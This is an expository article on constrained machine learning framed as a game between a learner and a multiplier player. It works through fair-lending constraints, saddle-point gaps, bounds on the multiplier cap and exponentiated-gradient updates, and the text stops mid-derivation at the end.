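# No-Regret Learning for Finding Saddle Points in Constrained Machine Learning

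## Constrained learning as a game between two players

Constrained learning trains a model to do well at its main task while keeping other measurable quantities within stated limits. For example, a bank may need a model that predicts loan defaults accurately and also approves applicants from different groups at similar rates. Standard training software minimises a single number, the loss, and has no place to enter limits. One solution is to treat the problem as a game between two routines in the same program, played over many rounds. The learner chooses a model, and the multiplier player sets a penalty for breaking each limit, raising it when the model breaks that limit. Suppose the learner responds to each set of penalties with the best model it can find, and the multiplier player uses a no-regret algorithm, which over time does nearly as well as the best fixed choice would have done. The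 average of their choices then approaches a saddle point, a pair of choices that neither player can improve alone, and this saddle point solves the original problem.

### A loan classifier with a limit

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018) illustrates the problem with lending. Each training record contains one borrower's features (such as income, payment history and loan amount), a protected attribute such as race, and a label for whether the borrower defaulted. A classifier h predicts default or repayment from the features. Deleting race from the features does not even out approval rates, because a postcode often correlates with race. So the lender sets an explicit constraint, for instance that the approval rates of two groups may differ by at most 5 percentage points, and looks for the most accurate classifier that meets it.

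In general form the problem is to

minimise f(h) over all available models h, subject to gₖ(h) ≤ 0 for k = 1, …, m.

Here f(h) is the average loss of model h, and gₖ(h) is how far h exceeds limit k. For the bank, f is the share of wrong predictions, and g₁ is the first group's approval rate minus the second group's, minus 0.05. A second constraint with the groups swapped covers the opposite imbalance. All these quantities are averages over fixed sets of people, which matters once the learner starts to mix models.

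### The Lagrangian as a payment

The prices are the multipliers λ₁, …, λₘ, one non-negative number per constraint. Adding each violation times its price to the loss gives the Lagrangian:

L(h, λ) = f(h) + λ₁g₁(h) + … + λₘgₘ(h).

Agarwal and colleagues treat this number as a payment from the learner to the multiplier player after both have chosen. The learner tries to minimize the payment, and the multiplier player tries to maximize it. The game is zero-sum because one player's loss is the other's gain.

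This game encodes the constrained problem. If a model violates a constraint, the multiplier player can make the Lagrangian arbitrarily large by increasing that constraint's multiplier. If the model satisfies every constraint, no choice of multipliers can raise the Lagrangian above the model's loss, f(h). A learner who minimises the worst-case Lagrangian therefore picks the model with the lowest loss among those that satisfy the constraints. Practical versions cap the sum of the multipliers at some number B, so the penalty for a violation is large but finite.

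A best response is a choice that is optimal against the opponent's current choice:

- for the learner, any h that minimises L(h, λ) with λ held fixed;
- for the multiplier player, any λ that maximises L(h, λ) with h held fixed.

The multiplier player can easily compute its best response, which is to put the full weight B on the most violated constraint, or to set every multiplier to zero if the model violates none. The learner's best response is to train a model with the multipliers held fixed, which for a classifier amounts to ordinary training on reweighted examples.

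At a saddle point each side is already playing a best response to the other. Writing Q for the learner's choice, for reasons that the next example brings out, a pair (Q†, λ†) is a saddle point if

L(Q†, λ) ≤ L(Q†, λ†) ≤ L(Q, λ†) for every allowed Q and λ.

Such a pair need not exist. The textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) gives an example in which one player chooses x to minimise (x − y)² and the other chooses y to maximise it, with both numbers between −1 and 1. If the minimiser commits first, its best choice is 0, and the maximiser can then make the payoff 1. If the maximiser commits first, the minimiser copies its choice and the payoff is 0. Whoever moves second has the advantage, so no pair of choices is stable.

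The minimax theorem names conditions under which the order of moves stops mattering:

min over Q of max over λ of L(Q, λ) = max over λ of min over Q of L(Q, λ).

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928 for games with finitely many actions and random play. A later generalisation guarantees a saddle point when the payment is continuous, convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's, and both players choose from convex, closed and bounded sets. It does not apply to Orabona's example because (x − y)² is convex in y rather than concave.

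### Why the learner mixes models

Take an invented bank with just two models to choose from and one binding limit of 5 points.

| | Error | Approval gap | Payment at multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model a | 10% | 15 points | 0.10 + 0.10λ |
| Model b | 20% | 0 points | 0.20 − 0.05λ |

If the learner must first commit to a single model, it has to choose b, the only one that satisfies the limit, and the error is 20%. If the multiplier player instead commits to a λ first, the learner picks whichever model has the lower Lagrangian. The multiplier player does best at λ = 2/3, where the Lagrangian is 0.167 for both models. The two orders of play give different values, 0.20 and 0.167, so this game has no saddle point either.

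A learner that can randomise can do better than b. If it uses model a for a random third of applicants and model b for the rest, the expected approval gap is exactly 5 points and the error is 16.7%. When λ = 2/3, the learner cannot gain by changing these proportions, because both models have the same penalised error. The multiplier player cannot gain by changing λ, because the violation is zero. This mixture and λ = 2/3 therefore form a saddle point, and its value of 0.167 is the lowest error any permitted mixture can reach.

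The same fix works in general. Let Q be a probability distribution over models, with its loss and each of its violations equal to the models' averages under Q. Then L(Q, λ) is linear in both Q and λ, however irregularly a model's loss and violations depend on its parameters. The set of distributions over models and the set of multipliers with total at most B are both convex. The minimax theorem then applies, and Agarwal and colleagues use this argument to show that their classification game has a saddle point.

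Without mixing, the learner may never have a best response that satisfies the constraints. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) gives an example with two parameters, in which the allowed region is a triangle inside a rectangle and the objective is strictly concave. Whatever the multipliers, the learner's best single choice is a corner of the rectangle, and all four corners lie outside the triangle. The game still has a mixed equilibrium.

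The mixture meets the limit only on average. One of its two models violates the limit by 10 points on its own, and two applicants with identical files can receive different answers.

Programs rarely reach a saddle point exactly, so they need a measure of distance from one. For a pair (Q′, λ′) the saddle-point gap is

max over λ of L(Q′, λ) − min over Q of L(Q, λ′).

The duality gap, as Orabona and many others call it, is never negative and is zero exactly at a saddle point. Computing it requires one best response from each player. "Duality gap" can also mean the difference between the two sides of the minimax equation (0.20 and 0.167 for the bank without mixing), which is a property of the problem and does not shrink with more computation.

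### Regret

If the players simply take turns playing best responses, they fail to find the saddle point for the invented bank. At λ = 0 the learner picks a, the multiplier player responds with λ = B, the learner switches to b, and the multiplier player returns to 0. The program uses each model half the time, and the average approval gap stays at 7.5 points however long it runs.

The fault lies with the multiplier player, and regret is the quantity that exposes it. Over T rounds, with choices h₁, …, h_T and λ₁, …, λ_T, the multiplier player's regret is what the best fixed λ would have collected, minus what the player did collect:

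max over λ of Σₜ L(hₜ, λ) − Σₜ L(hₜ, λₜ).

The learner's regret is the mirror image, what it paid minus what the best fixed mixture would have paid:

Σₜ L(hₜ, λₜ) − min over Q of Σₜ L(Q, λₜ).

An algorithm is no-regret if its regret divided by T goes to zero (or below) whatever the opponent does. In the back-and-forth just described, the multiplier player sets λ = B only when the learner has already moved to the model that satisfies the constraint. Keeping λ = B throughout would have given the multiplier player a payoff 0.05B higher per round, so its regret divided by T does not go to zero.

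Orabona opens with a game in which it is easy to guarantee low regret against every possible opponent. In each round, an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, you guess it, and your loss is the squared error. Guessing the average of all past numbers keeps your regret over T rounds below 4 + 4 ln T, or about 0.03 per round when T is 1,000. This holds even if the adversary sees each guess before picking the number.

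For the bank, a gentler multiplier player is enough. It starts at λ = 0 and adds the latest violation after each round, never letting λ fall below zero. The learner picks a for seven rounds, until λ reaches 0.7, then picks b once, and from then on repeats the pattern a, b, b. After 100 rounds, the learner has picked a 38 times and the average approval gap is 5.7 points. After 1,000 rounds the gap is 5.07. λ and the learner's choice keep changing, but the average play approaches the right mixture. The learner needs no learning algorithm because it sees λₜ before choosing, so its best responses have zero or negative regret. A general theorem bounds the saddle-point gap of the average play by the sum of the two players' average regrets.

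### Where the method came from

In a 1949 RAND report, George W. Brown proposed solving a game by fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly best responds to the opponent's whole record so far. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the procedure converges to the value of any finite zero-sum game, but convergence can be very slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the saddle-point gap after t rounds shrinks like 1/√t. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, refuted the conjecture, even for play without ties after the first move, with a 10-by-10 game in which the gap shrinks only like t^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then built games with rate t^(−1/k) for every integer k ≥ 2. For k = 8, the game has 76 actions per player, and halving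 the gap takes about 256 times as many rounds.

Fictitious play follows the best choice on past rounds, with nothing to limit how sharply that choice changes from one round to the next. Littlestone and Warmuth's work on online prediction provided a remedy, which was to adjust weights by small multiplications. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) let one player run such an algorithm while the other best responds, and showed that the averages of both players' choices are approximately optimal. The argument also gave them a short proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem. They were also motivated by a practical limit of linear programming, which solves a zero-sum game exactly but needs the full payoff matrix, and that matrix may be unknown or far too large. A learner with one row for every possible classifier faces this problem. Agarwal and colleagues adopted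 the scheme for constrained classification in 2018.

### What a fixed penalty leaves to guesswork

Deep learning practitioners usually choose the coefficients once, by hand, and minimise f(h) + c₁g₁(h) + … + cₘgₘ(h) with them fixed. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that this is the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. In a convex problem, the approach is sound if the coefficients equal the multipliers at the saddle point, but nobody knows those values beforehand. A coefficient also fixes a rate of exchange between loss and violation without specifying the level the model will reach. Anyone at the bank can discuss a limit of 5 points, but they can't tell what a coefficient of 2/3 will achieve until training is over. In one of the paper's examples, a neural network had to have at least half its parameters at zero. A bisection search over the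 coefficient took seven full training runs, two to bracket the target and five to narrow it down, whereas a constrained method can do the job in one.

In non-convex problems, the right coefficient may not exist. Ramirez and colleagues minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1. The minimiser is π/2 for every coefficient below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 for every coefficient above 1, where the objective is at its worst. The invented bank behaves the same way, with a jump from a to b at 2/3. Choosing between the two points at random can meet the limit on average. Drawing π/2 with probability ε and 0 otherwise gives an average sine of exactly ε and an average cosine of 1 − ε. For ε = 0.5, the average objective is 0.5, against 0.87 for the best single point that meets the limit.

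The comparison of seven runs with one applies only to a method that updates the multipliers at every gradient step inside a single run. A loop that trains a fresh model in each round can easily use more runs than a bisection, and with one constraint and a tolerable imbalance either way, bisection may be the sensible choice. The game is more useful when there are several constraints, whose coefficients interact and need tuning jointly, or when the solution has to be a mixture. It also makes the limit explicit, so moving it from 5 points to 8 is a visible decision, whereas lowering a coefficient looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues themselves accept that a penalty better describes a quantity that is only a preference with no natural threshold.

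The procedure loops until the saddle-point gap is small enough, then returns the mixture that draws each trained model with equal probability.

1. Set the multipliers λₜ.
2. Train a model hₜ that minimises L(h, λₜ).
3. Measure the violations g₁(hₜ), …, gₘ(hₜ).
4. Update the multipliers, up for broken limits and down for limits with room to spare, and repeat.

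## Stating the constraints and bounding the multipliers

Before training, the user has to write the constraints in a form the learner can train against and choose a cap B on the sum of the multipliers. If B is too low, the trained mixture violates the constraints no matter how long training runs.

### Limits on conditional averages

Agarwal and colleagues write the requirements together as

Mμ(h) ≤ c.

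Each entry of the vector μ(h) is a conditional average. Each record in a fixed set gets a number between 0 and 1, which may depend on the model's prediction, and the entry is the average of these numbers. An approval rate is the simplest case, with 1 for an approved applicant and 0 for a refused one. Each row of the matrix M holds the coefficients that combine these averages for one constraint, and the vector c holds the limits. The violation gₖ(h) is entry k of Mμ(h) minus cₖ.

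Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group. The bank's two constraints, which tolerate a gap of 5 points, become two rows of M:

| Approval rate, group 1 | Approval rate, group 2 | Limit c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.05 |

Agarwal and colleagues instead compare each group's approval rate with the overall rate, which takes two rows per group and extends to any number of groups. The same tolerance then permits a different gap between groups, depending on their sizes. With two groups of equal size, each group's rate differs from the overall rate by half the gap, so a tolerance of 5 points permits a gap of 10. If one group makes up 10% of applicants, its rate differs from the overall rate by nine tenths of the gap, so the same tolerance permits a gap of 5.6 points.

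The "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines also fits this form. Under the rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. For two groups, the rows are (−1, 0.8) and (0.8, −1), and both limits are zero.

Demographic parity has two known flaws. A lender can satisfy it by judging one group carefully and approving the other at random, as long as the approval rates match. It also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups repay at different rates. Equalized odds avoids both flaws by requiring approval rates to match among people who repaid and, separately, among people who defaulted.

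| Group 1, repaid | Group 2, repaid | Group 1, defaulted | Group 2, defaulted | Limit c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The set of records in each average must not depend on the model. Calibration violates this condition. It requires that people who receive the same prediction default at the same rate in every group, so the model's predictions determine whose outcomes enter each average. Predictive parity, which compares across groups the share of approved applicants who repay, violates it for the same reason.

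The condition matters because the game relies on a mixture's violations being the average of its models' violations. Suppose one model approves 100 applicants, of whom 90 repay (90%), and another approves 900, of whom 630 repay (70%). If a fair coin toss decides which model to use, on average 500 people are approved and 360 repay. That is a repayment share of 72%, whereas averaging the two models' shares would give 80%.

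### Ratios

Some ratios need only a rearrangement. "At least 90% of approved applicants in group 1 must repay" is the same as

0.9 × (share of group 1 approved) − (share of group 1 approved and repaying) ≤ 0,

and both shares are averages over the whole group. The F-measure, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, yields to the same step. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the shares of true positives, false positives and false negatives. A floor of 0.8 becomes 0.8(2TP + FP + FN) − 2TP ≤ 0.

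Rearranging the constraint changes the units of the violation. If a model approves 10% of group 1 and exceeds the repayment limit above by 0.01, only 80% of those approved repay. The tolerance therefore has to be smaller when the denominator is smaller.

Multiplying out fails when a requirement compares two ratios that both depend on the model, such as the F-measures of two groups. For these cases Narasimhan, Cotter and Gupta (2019), in *Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium*, add extra variables. Take the requirement that group 1's F-measure exceed group 2's by at most 0.01. Since 1 − F is itself a ratio, (FP + FN)/(2TP + FP + FN), the requirement says that F for group 1 plus 1 − F for group 2 is at most 1.01. For each of the two ratios, introduce a number a that is at least the numerator and a number b that is at most the denominator. The requirement then splits into

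- four linear constraints that tie each a and b to the model's rates;
- one non-linear constraint, a₁/b₁ + a₂/b₂ ≤ 1.01, in which the model does not appear.

A third player chooses the extra variables, so the learner's objective is still a weighted sum of rates. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the game converges when the non-linear function is convex. Examples of such constraints are limits on the G-mean (the square root of the true-positive rate times the true-negative rate) and on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another.

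A sum of ratios is not convex, so the method is a heuristic for F-measure gaps and predictive parity. On the COMPAS data about reoffending in the US, a model trained for F-measure alone scored 0.671 on test data and exceeded the permitted gap of 0.01 by 0.11. The constrained version scored 0.618 and still exceeded the limit by 0.04.

### What the cap guarantees

Without a cap, the saddle-point gap of a mixture that misses a limit by a hair would be infinite, and no regret bound could hold. With a cap, the multiplier player's best response costs the learner at most B times the worst violation, so the learner is in effect minimising

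f(Q) + B × (worst violation of Q, or zero if there is none).

The hypothetical bank mixes model a (10% error, 15-point gap) with model b (20% error, no gap) under a 5-point limit on the gap. Moving all applicants from b to a lowers the error by 0.10 and widens the gap by 0.15. If the multiplier bound B is below 2/3, the reduction in error outweighs the penalty for the wider gap, so the learner uses model a alone. This exceeds the limit by 10 points, and more rounds do not help.

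A larger cap brings the game closer to the constrained problem. Suppose the program stops at a pair (Q̂, λ̂) where neither player can gain more than ν by changing only its own choice. Let v be the largest amount by which Q̂ exceeds any limit, or zero if it meets them all. Two comparisons show what the pair guarantees.

1. The multiplier player could have switched to its best response, for a payoff of f(Q̂) + Bv. It would have gained at most ν, so L(Q̂, λ̂) ≥ f(Q̂) + Bv − ν.
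2. The learner could have switched to Q\*, the best mixture that meets every limit. Multipliers only ever lower the Lagrangian of such a mixture, so L(Q̂, λ̂) ≤ L(Q\*, λ̂) + ν ≤ f(Q\*) + ν.

Together they give

f(Q̂) + Bv ≤ f(Q\*) + 2ν.

Because Bv is never negative, the error of Q̂ is at most 2ν above the best feasible error. It can also be lower, if Q̂ breaks a limit. And because errors lie between 0 and 1, f(Q\*) − f(Q̂) is at most 1, so

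v ≤ (1 + 2ν)/B.

Agarwal and colleagues prove both bounds. The measured saddle-point gap can replace 2ν throughout, since it is the sum of the two players' possible gains.

The bound on violation is weak. With B = 10 and ν = 0.01, it permits a violation of 0.102, so a lender with a 5-point limit could have a gap of 15.2 points. Reducing the permitted violation to one point requires B = 102, and the number of rounds grows with the square of B.

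### A sharper bound, and how to choose B

The weak step is assuming that breaking the limits could lower the error by as much as 1. The optimal multipliers λ\*, from a saddle point of the game without a cap, give a better estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a multiplier as a shadow price, the rate at which the best achievable value improves as the limit loosens. For the bank, moving the limit from 5 points to 6 lowers the best error from 16.67% to 16%, or two thirds of a point of error per point of gap, so λ\* is 2/3.

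At λ\* no mixture has a Lagrangian below f(Q\*), and that includes Q̂. None of its violations exceeds v, so

f(Q\*) ≤ f(Q̂) + ‖λ\*‖₁v,

where ‖λ\*‖₁ is the total of the optimal multipliers. Breaking the limits by v can therefore lower the error by at most ‖λ\*‖₁v. Putting this into the earlier inequality gives Bv ≤ 2ν + ‖λ\*‖₁v, and hence, whenever B exceeds ‖λ\*‖₁,

v ≤ 2ν/(B − ‖λ\*‖₁).

For the bank with B = 10 and ν = 0.01, the permitted violation falls from 10.2 points to 0.21. With B fixed, it now also shrinks to zero as ν does.

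Nobody knows λ\* before training, but Slater's condition bounds its size. The condition requires some mixture Q̃ that meets every limit with slack ξ, meaning gₖ(Q̃) ≤ −ξ for every k. The Lagrangian of Q̃ at λ\* is also at least f(Q\*), so

f(Q\*) ≤ f(Q̃) − ξ‖λ\*‖₁, and therefore ‖λ\*‖₁ ≤ (f(Q̃) − f(Q\*))/ξ ≤ (loss range)/ξ.

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains geometrically why the multiplier is finite. Each choice is a point on a graph, with its violation on the horizontal axis and its loss on the vertical axis. The multiplier is the steepness of a line that passes through the optimum and has every point on or above it. If some choice is strictly inside the limit, the line cannot be vertical, so the multiplier cannot be infinite.

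A model that approves everyone is strictly feasible for the parity constraints above. It has no gap between groups under either definition, so its slack equals the tolerance. If 20% of applicants default, its error is 0.20, and with a 5-point tolerance the optimal multipliers total at most 0.20/0.05 = 4. Using the full loss range of 1 instead of 0.20 would give a bound of 20. Training a model without constraints tightens the estimate further, because its loss cannot exceed f(Q\*).

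The user can then set B as follows.

1. Find a model that meets every limit with slack ξ, and note its loss.
2. Train one model without constraints, and note its loss.
3. Divide the difference between the two losses by ξ. Call the result Λ; the optimal multipliers total at most Λ.
4. Decide how much excess error and how much violation are tolerable, and set B = Λ + (tolerable excess error)/(tolerable violation).

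For the bank, model b has a loss of 0.20 and slack of 0.05, and the unconstrained model has a loss of 0.10, so Λ = (0.20 − 0.10)/0.05 = 2. Allowing one percentage point of excess error (2ν = 0.01) and half a point of violation gives B = 4. The fourth step follows from the bounds, given that the number of rounds grows with (B/ν)². A smaller B would need a smaller ν to keep the violation within tolerance, and a larger B would add rounds for no benefit.

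Published rules for setting the cap are special cases. *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints* (2026) sets it to Λ + 1, which suits equal tolerances for error and violation. *Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints* (Slivkins, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that repeatedly choose an action under limits on resource use. With rewards between 0 and 1, it sets the cap to 2/ξ, twice the largest possible total, and the violation is then at most 4ν/B.

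Slivkins and colleagues also remove the remaining violation by training against slightly tighter limits. If a lender's bound permits half a point of violation, the lender can recompute Λ with the smaller slack and then train with a limit of 4.5 points to stay within 5 on the training data.

The rule depends on units, because B caps an unweighted sum of multipliers. If one constraint is measured as a fraction and another in dollars, the violation in dollars will dominate. Dividing each constraint by the smallest violation that would matter puts all the constraints on a common scale.

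### When the limits cannot all hold

These bounds hold only if some mixture meets every limit, because the derivation compares Q̂ with a feasible Q\*. If none does, the program gives no error message. The capped game still has a saddle point, so the gap still closes and the loop stops as usual.

Suppose the bank adds a second limit, an error of at most 12%. Meeting it requires using model a for at least 80% of applicants, but the gap limit allows at most a third. With B = 10, the game settles at using model a for 52% of applicants. The gap is then 7.8 points and the error 14.8%, each 2.8 points over its limit. The multipliers are 4.4 for the gap and 5.6 for the error, which sum to the cap of 10.

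Multipliers at the cap can also mean that B is too small. Doubling B tells the two cases apart:

| Total of the average multipliers | Violation after doubling B | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Well below B | Already within tolerance | None; the cap is large enough |
| At or near B | Falls to within tolerance | B was too small |
| At or near B | Levels off above zero | The limits conflict |

Violation can also level off because the learner's training routine fails to find the best response, so it is worth proving that no mixture meets every limit. A mixture that meets every limit has a Lagrangian no higher than its loss, whatever the multipliers. So if the learner's best response to λ̂ has a Lagrangian above the highest loss any model can have, no such mixture exists. In the example, the best response has a Lagrangian of 0.428 and no mixture of a and b has an error above 0.20, so the limits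 cannot all be met. The proof is only as reliable as the best response, because a poorly trained model overstates the minimum Lagrangian.

A trial run can show in advance whether the constraints can all be met. The game is played on the constraints alone, with multipliers that sum to exactly 1. Its value is the smallest maximum violation that any mixture can reach. For the bank's two limits, the value is 0.028, so they conflict. For the gap limit alone, it is −0.05, which gives the slack ξ that the rule for B needs.

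Some requirements can be satisfied together only by a model too inaccurate to be useful. Suppose 90% of group 1 and 70% of group 2 repay their loans. If equalized odds holds exactly, the gap between the groups' approval rates is 0.2 times the gap between the approval rates of repayers and defaulters. Limiting the first gap to 5 percentage points therefore limits the second to 25. A model that approves everyone satisfies both requirements, so the multipliers settle and the violation falls, and the conflict appears as higher error.

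When limits conflict, the form of the cap on the multipliers determines by default which ones are violated. A cap on the multipliers' total penalises the largest violation, which is why the bank misses both of its limits by the same 2.8 points. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) caps each multiplier separately and shows that this penalises the sum of the violations, which tends to concentrate them on a few constraints. With separate caps above 2, the bank would meet its gap limit exactly and miss its error limit by 4.7 points.

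Another option, resilient constrained learning, loosens each limit by an amount uₖ and penalizes the loosening. In *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026), the penalty is quadratic with strength β, which makes the best loosening uₖ = λₖ/β, so the constraints with the largest multipliers loosen most. In the code, this subtracts λₖ/β from the gradient in each multiplier update. *Feasible Learning* (2025) uses such slack variables to guarantee that a solution exists even when the original limits conflict. As β grows, the problem approaches the original one. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies the idea to fine-tuning language models and varies β to trade off the objective against constraint satisfaction.

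All of these methods return a model that breaks at least one stated limit. When the limit is a legal or safety requirement, it is better to use the multipliers to diagnose the problem. Boero and colleagues show that large multipliers mark the constraints to which the optimum is most sensitive. The people responsible can then change a limit openly and run the program again.

### Without Slater's condition

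Slater's condition fails when a requirement cannot be satisfied with slack, for example exact parity. Finite optimal multipliers may still exist. If the bank demands a gap of exactly zero, only model b qualifies, and any λ of at least 2/3 is optimal. A finite training set admits only finitely many sets of predictions, so choosing a mixture is a linear program. A feasible linear program with a bounded loss always has finite optimal multipliers. The sharper bound therefore holds for a large enough B, but the user no longer has a formula for how large B must be.

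With a continuous range of choices, finite optimal multipliers may not exist. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, the loss is 1 − x, and the constraint is x² ≤ 0, then only x = 0 is allowed. When the multiplier is capped at B ≥ 1/2, the solution of the game is x = 1/(2B), which violates the constraint by 1/(4B²) however large B is.

The weaker bound, (1 + 2ν)/B, requires only a feasible mixture, so when the slack is unknown, B can be increased with the length of the run. The ν reached after T rounds is roughly proportional to B/√T. If B is proportional to T^(1/4), both the excess error and the violation shrink like T^(−1/4), compared with 1/√T when the slack is known. Halving them then takes 16 times as many rounds instead of 4. Slivkins and colleagues obtain these two rates for resource limits. Narasimhan and colleagues also use a cap that grows with T for a learner that trains on smooth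 approximations of the rates, because their argument from slack does not hold when the two players optimise different functions.

Agarwal and colleagues assume no slack either. For most families of classifiers, they let B grow like √n, where n is the number of training examples, and ν shrink like 1/√n. If the constants are 1, a training set of 10,000 examples gives B = 100 and ν = 0.01, and the permitted violation is about one percentage point.

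Yu, Lee and Lee (2026) show in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* that the slower rate can be avoided when a learner faces a new convex loss and a randomly drawn constraint in each round. Earlier bounds on the total violation in this setting grew like √T/ξ, so they became useless as the slack ξ approached zero. Yu and colleagues prove regret of order √T and total violation of order √T log T, with no dependence on the slack or on the size of the optimal multipliers.

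When the constraints have slack, a strictly feasible choice makes the violation negative, which pulls large multipliers back down. Yu and colleagues get the same effect by subtracting a correction in the multiplier update every round. The size of the correction adapts to how large the multipliers have been. Their theorem covers a learner that takes gradient steps over a bounded convex set, so it doesn't apply directly to a loop that retrains a classifier each round.

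*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) achieves regret and constraint violation of about √T for multi-step decision problems whose constraints are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, even when no solution is strictly feasible.

*Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) proves a lower bound on total violation when measurements have noise of size σ and the learner has no strictly feasible point to rely on. Any algorithm that guarantees regret of order √T then has a worst-case total violation of order at least σ√(T log T), even for one fixed linear constraint. This suggests that some logarithmic factor is unavoidable when measurements are noisy.

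The simplest remedy for a lender is to replace exact parity with a tolerance of one percentage point. The model that approves everyone then has a slack of 0.01, so with a 20% default rate the optimal multipliers total at most 20.

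## Choosing the multiplier update, and why the averages converge

After writing the constraints and choosing the cap B, the user chooses a rule for updating the multipliers each round. Any no-regret rule works, because the saddle-point gap of the average play is at most the multiplier player's regret divided by the number of rounds. The rules differ in how fast this bound shrinks, mainly because it depends on the number of constraints differently for each rule.

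### The proof

In round t the multiplier player sets λₜ, and the learner sees λₜ and answers with a best response hₜ. After T rounds, let Q̄ be the mixture that draws each of h₁, …, h_T with equal probability, let λ̄ be the average of λ₁, …, λ_T, and let P be the average payment:

P = (1/T) Σₜ L(hₜ, λₜ).

The learner's behaviour bounds P from above, and the multiplier player's regret R bounds it from below.

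1. Since hₜ is a best response, L(hₜ, λₜ) ≤ L(Q, λₜ) for every mixture Q. Averaging over the rounds gives P ≤ (1/T) Σₜ L(Q, λₜ).
2. The Lagrangian is linear in the multipliers, so the right-hand side equals L(Q, λ̄). This holds for every Q, including the best one against λ̄, and therefore P ≤ min over Q of L(Q, λ̄).
3. By the definition of regret, no fixed λ would have collected more than R above what the multiplier player did collect. Dividing by T gives (1/T) Σₜ L(hₜ, λ) ≤ P + R/T for every allowed λ.
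4. The loss and violations of Q̄ are the averages over h₁, …, h_T, so the left-hand side equals L(Q̄, λ). Hence P ≥ max over λ of L(Q̄, λ) − R/T.

Combining steps 2 and 4,

max over λ of L(Q̄, λ) − min over Q of L(Q, λ̄) ≤ R/T.

The left-hand side is the saddle-point gap of the averages. Steps 2 and 4 both rely on averaging, so the result covers Q̄ and λ̄ but not the pair from the last round.

We can check the theorem on the invented bank's 100-round run, which used the simple additive update, with B = 4. The Lagrangian averaged 0.162 and would have averaged 0.190 with λ fixed at 4, so the regret per round was 0.028. The learner's best response to λ̄ = 0.672 gives a Lagrangian of 0.166. The saddle-point gap is therefore 0.190 − 0.166 = 0.024, which is below 0.028, as the theorem requires.

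The argument is Freund and Schapire's with the roles swapped. In their version, the minimising player learned and its opponent best responded. The proof does not assume that the order of moves is irrelevant, so it also proves the minimax theorem. A no-regret algorithm makes R/T as small as desired, so the two sides of the minimax equation must be equal. The blog post *No Regret Algorithms from the Min Max Theorem* (2020) works in the other direction, from the minimax theorem to a no-regret algorithm, which it builds by solving a small zero-sum game with linear programming. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows Orabona and applies the same pair of inequalities to a reinforcement learning problem.

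Agarwal and colleagues bound each player's possible gain separately by R/T, while the argument above bounds the sum of the two gains by R/T. The 2ν in the bounds on error and violation can therefore be replaced by R/T, half of what their theorem gives.

The gap also limits the violation directly. Suppose Q̄ exceeds some limit by v. The multiplier player could add its unused weight, B minus the total of λ̄, to that constraint and gain v for each unit. That gain cannot exceed the gap, so

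v ≤ gap/(B − ‖λ̄‖₁).

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) prove this bound in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*. Unlike the earlier bound, it uses the multipliers from the run instead of the unknown optimal ones. For the bank, it gives 0.0236/3.328, or 0.71 percentage points, and the actual violation was 0.70.

### Exponentiated gradient

Agarwal and colleagues use exponentiated gradient, which Kivinen and Warmuth introduced in 1997. It keeps a score θₖ for each constraint.

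1. Set every θₖ to zero.
2. Set each multiplier to λₖ = B exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)).
3. Train a best response hₜ to these multipliers.
4. Add ηgₖ(hₜ) to each θₖ and return to step 2.

The step size is η. With η = 1, a violation of 0.1 multiplies that constraint's weight by e^0.1, an increase of about 10.5% before rescaling.

The 1 in the denominator is the weight of a spare coordinate. Basic exponentiated gradient divides a fixed total among its options, so without the spare coordinate the multipliers would sum to B even when the model easily met every constraint. The spare coordinate acts as an extra constraint whose violation is always zero, and it takes up part of the total so that the real constraints' multipliers can sum to less than B.

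Let G be the largest absolute value that any gₖ can take for a single model, counting slack as well as violation. The regret is then at most

B log(m + 1)/η + ηG²BT,

where log is the natural logarithm. The proof tracks the total weight W = 1 + Σₖ exp(θₖ).

- W starts at m + 1, because every score starts at zero.
- Let sₜ be the amount the player collects from the constraints in round t, divided by B. In that round W grows by a factor of at most exp(ηsₜ + η²G²). This step uses eˣ ≤ 1 + x + x², which holds for x ≤ 1, so it needs ηG ≤ 1.
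- After T rounds W is at least exp(θₖ) for every k, and θₖ is η times the total of constraint k's violations. W is also at least 1.

Taking logarithms shows that η times any one constraint's total violation is at most log(m + 1) + η Σₜ sₜ + η²G²T. Multiplying by B/η turns the left-hand side into the total payoff the player would have received by keeping all of B on that constraint. The best fixed λ either puts all of B on one constraint or sets every multiplier to zero, so the bound covers every fixed choice.

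The first term of the regret is the cost of starting without knowing which constraints matter, and larger steps reduce it. The second is the cost of overreacting to each round, and larger steps increase it. The best balance is η = √(log(m + 1)/T)/G, which gives

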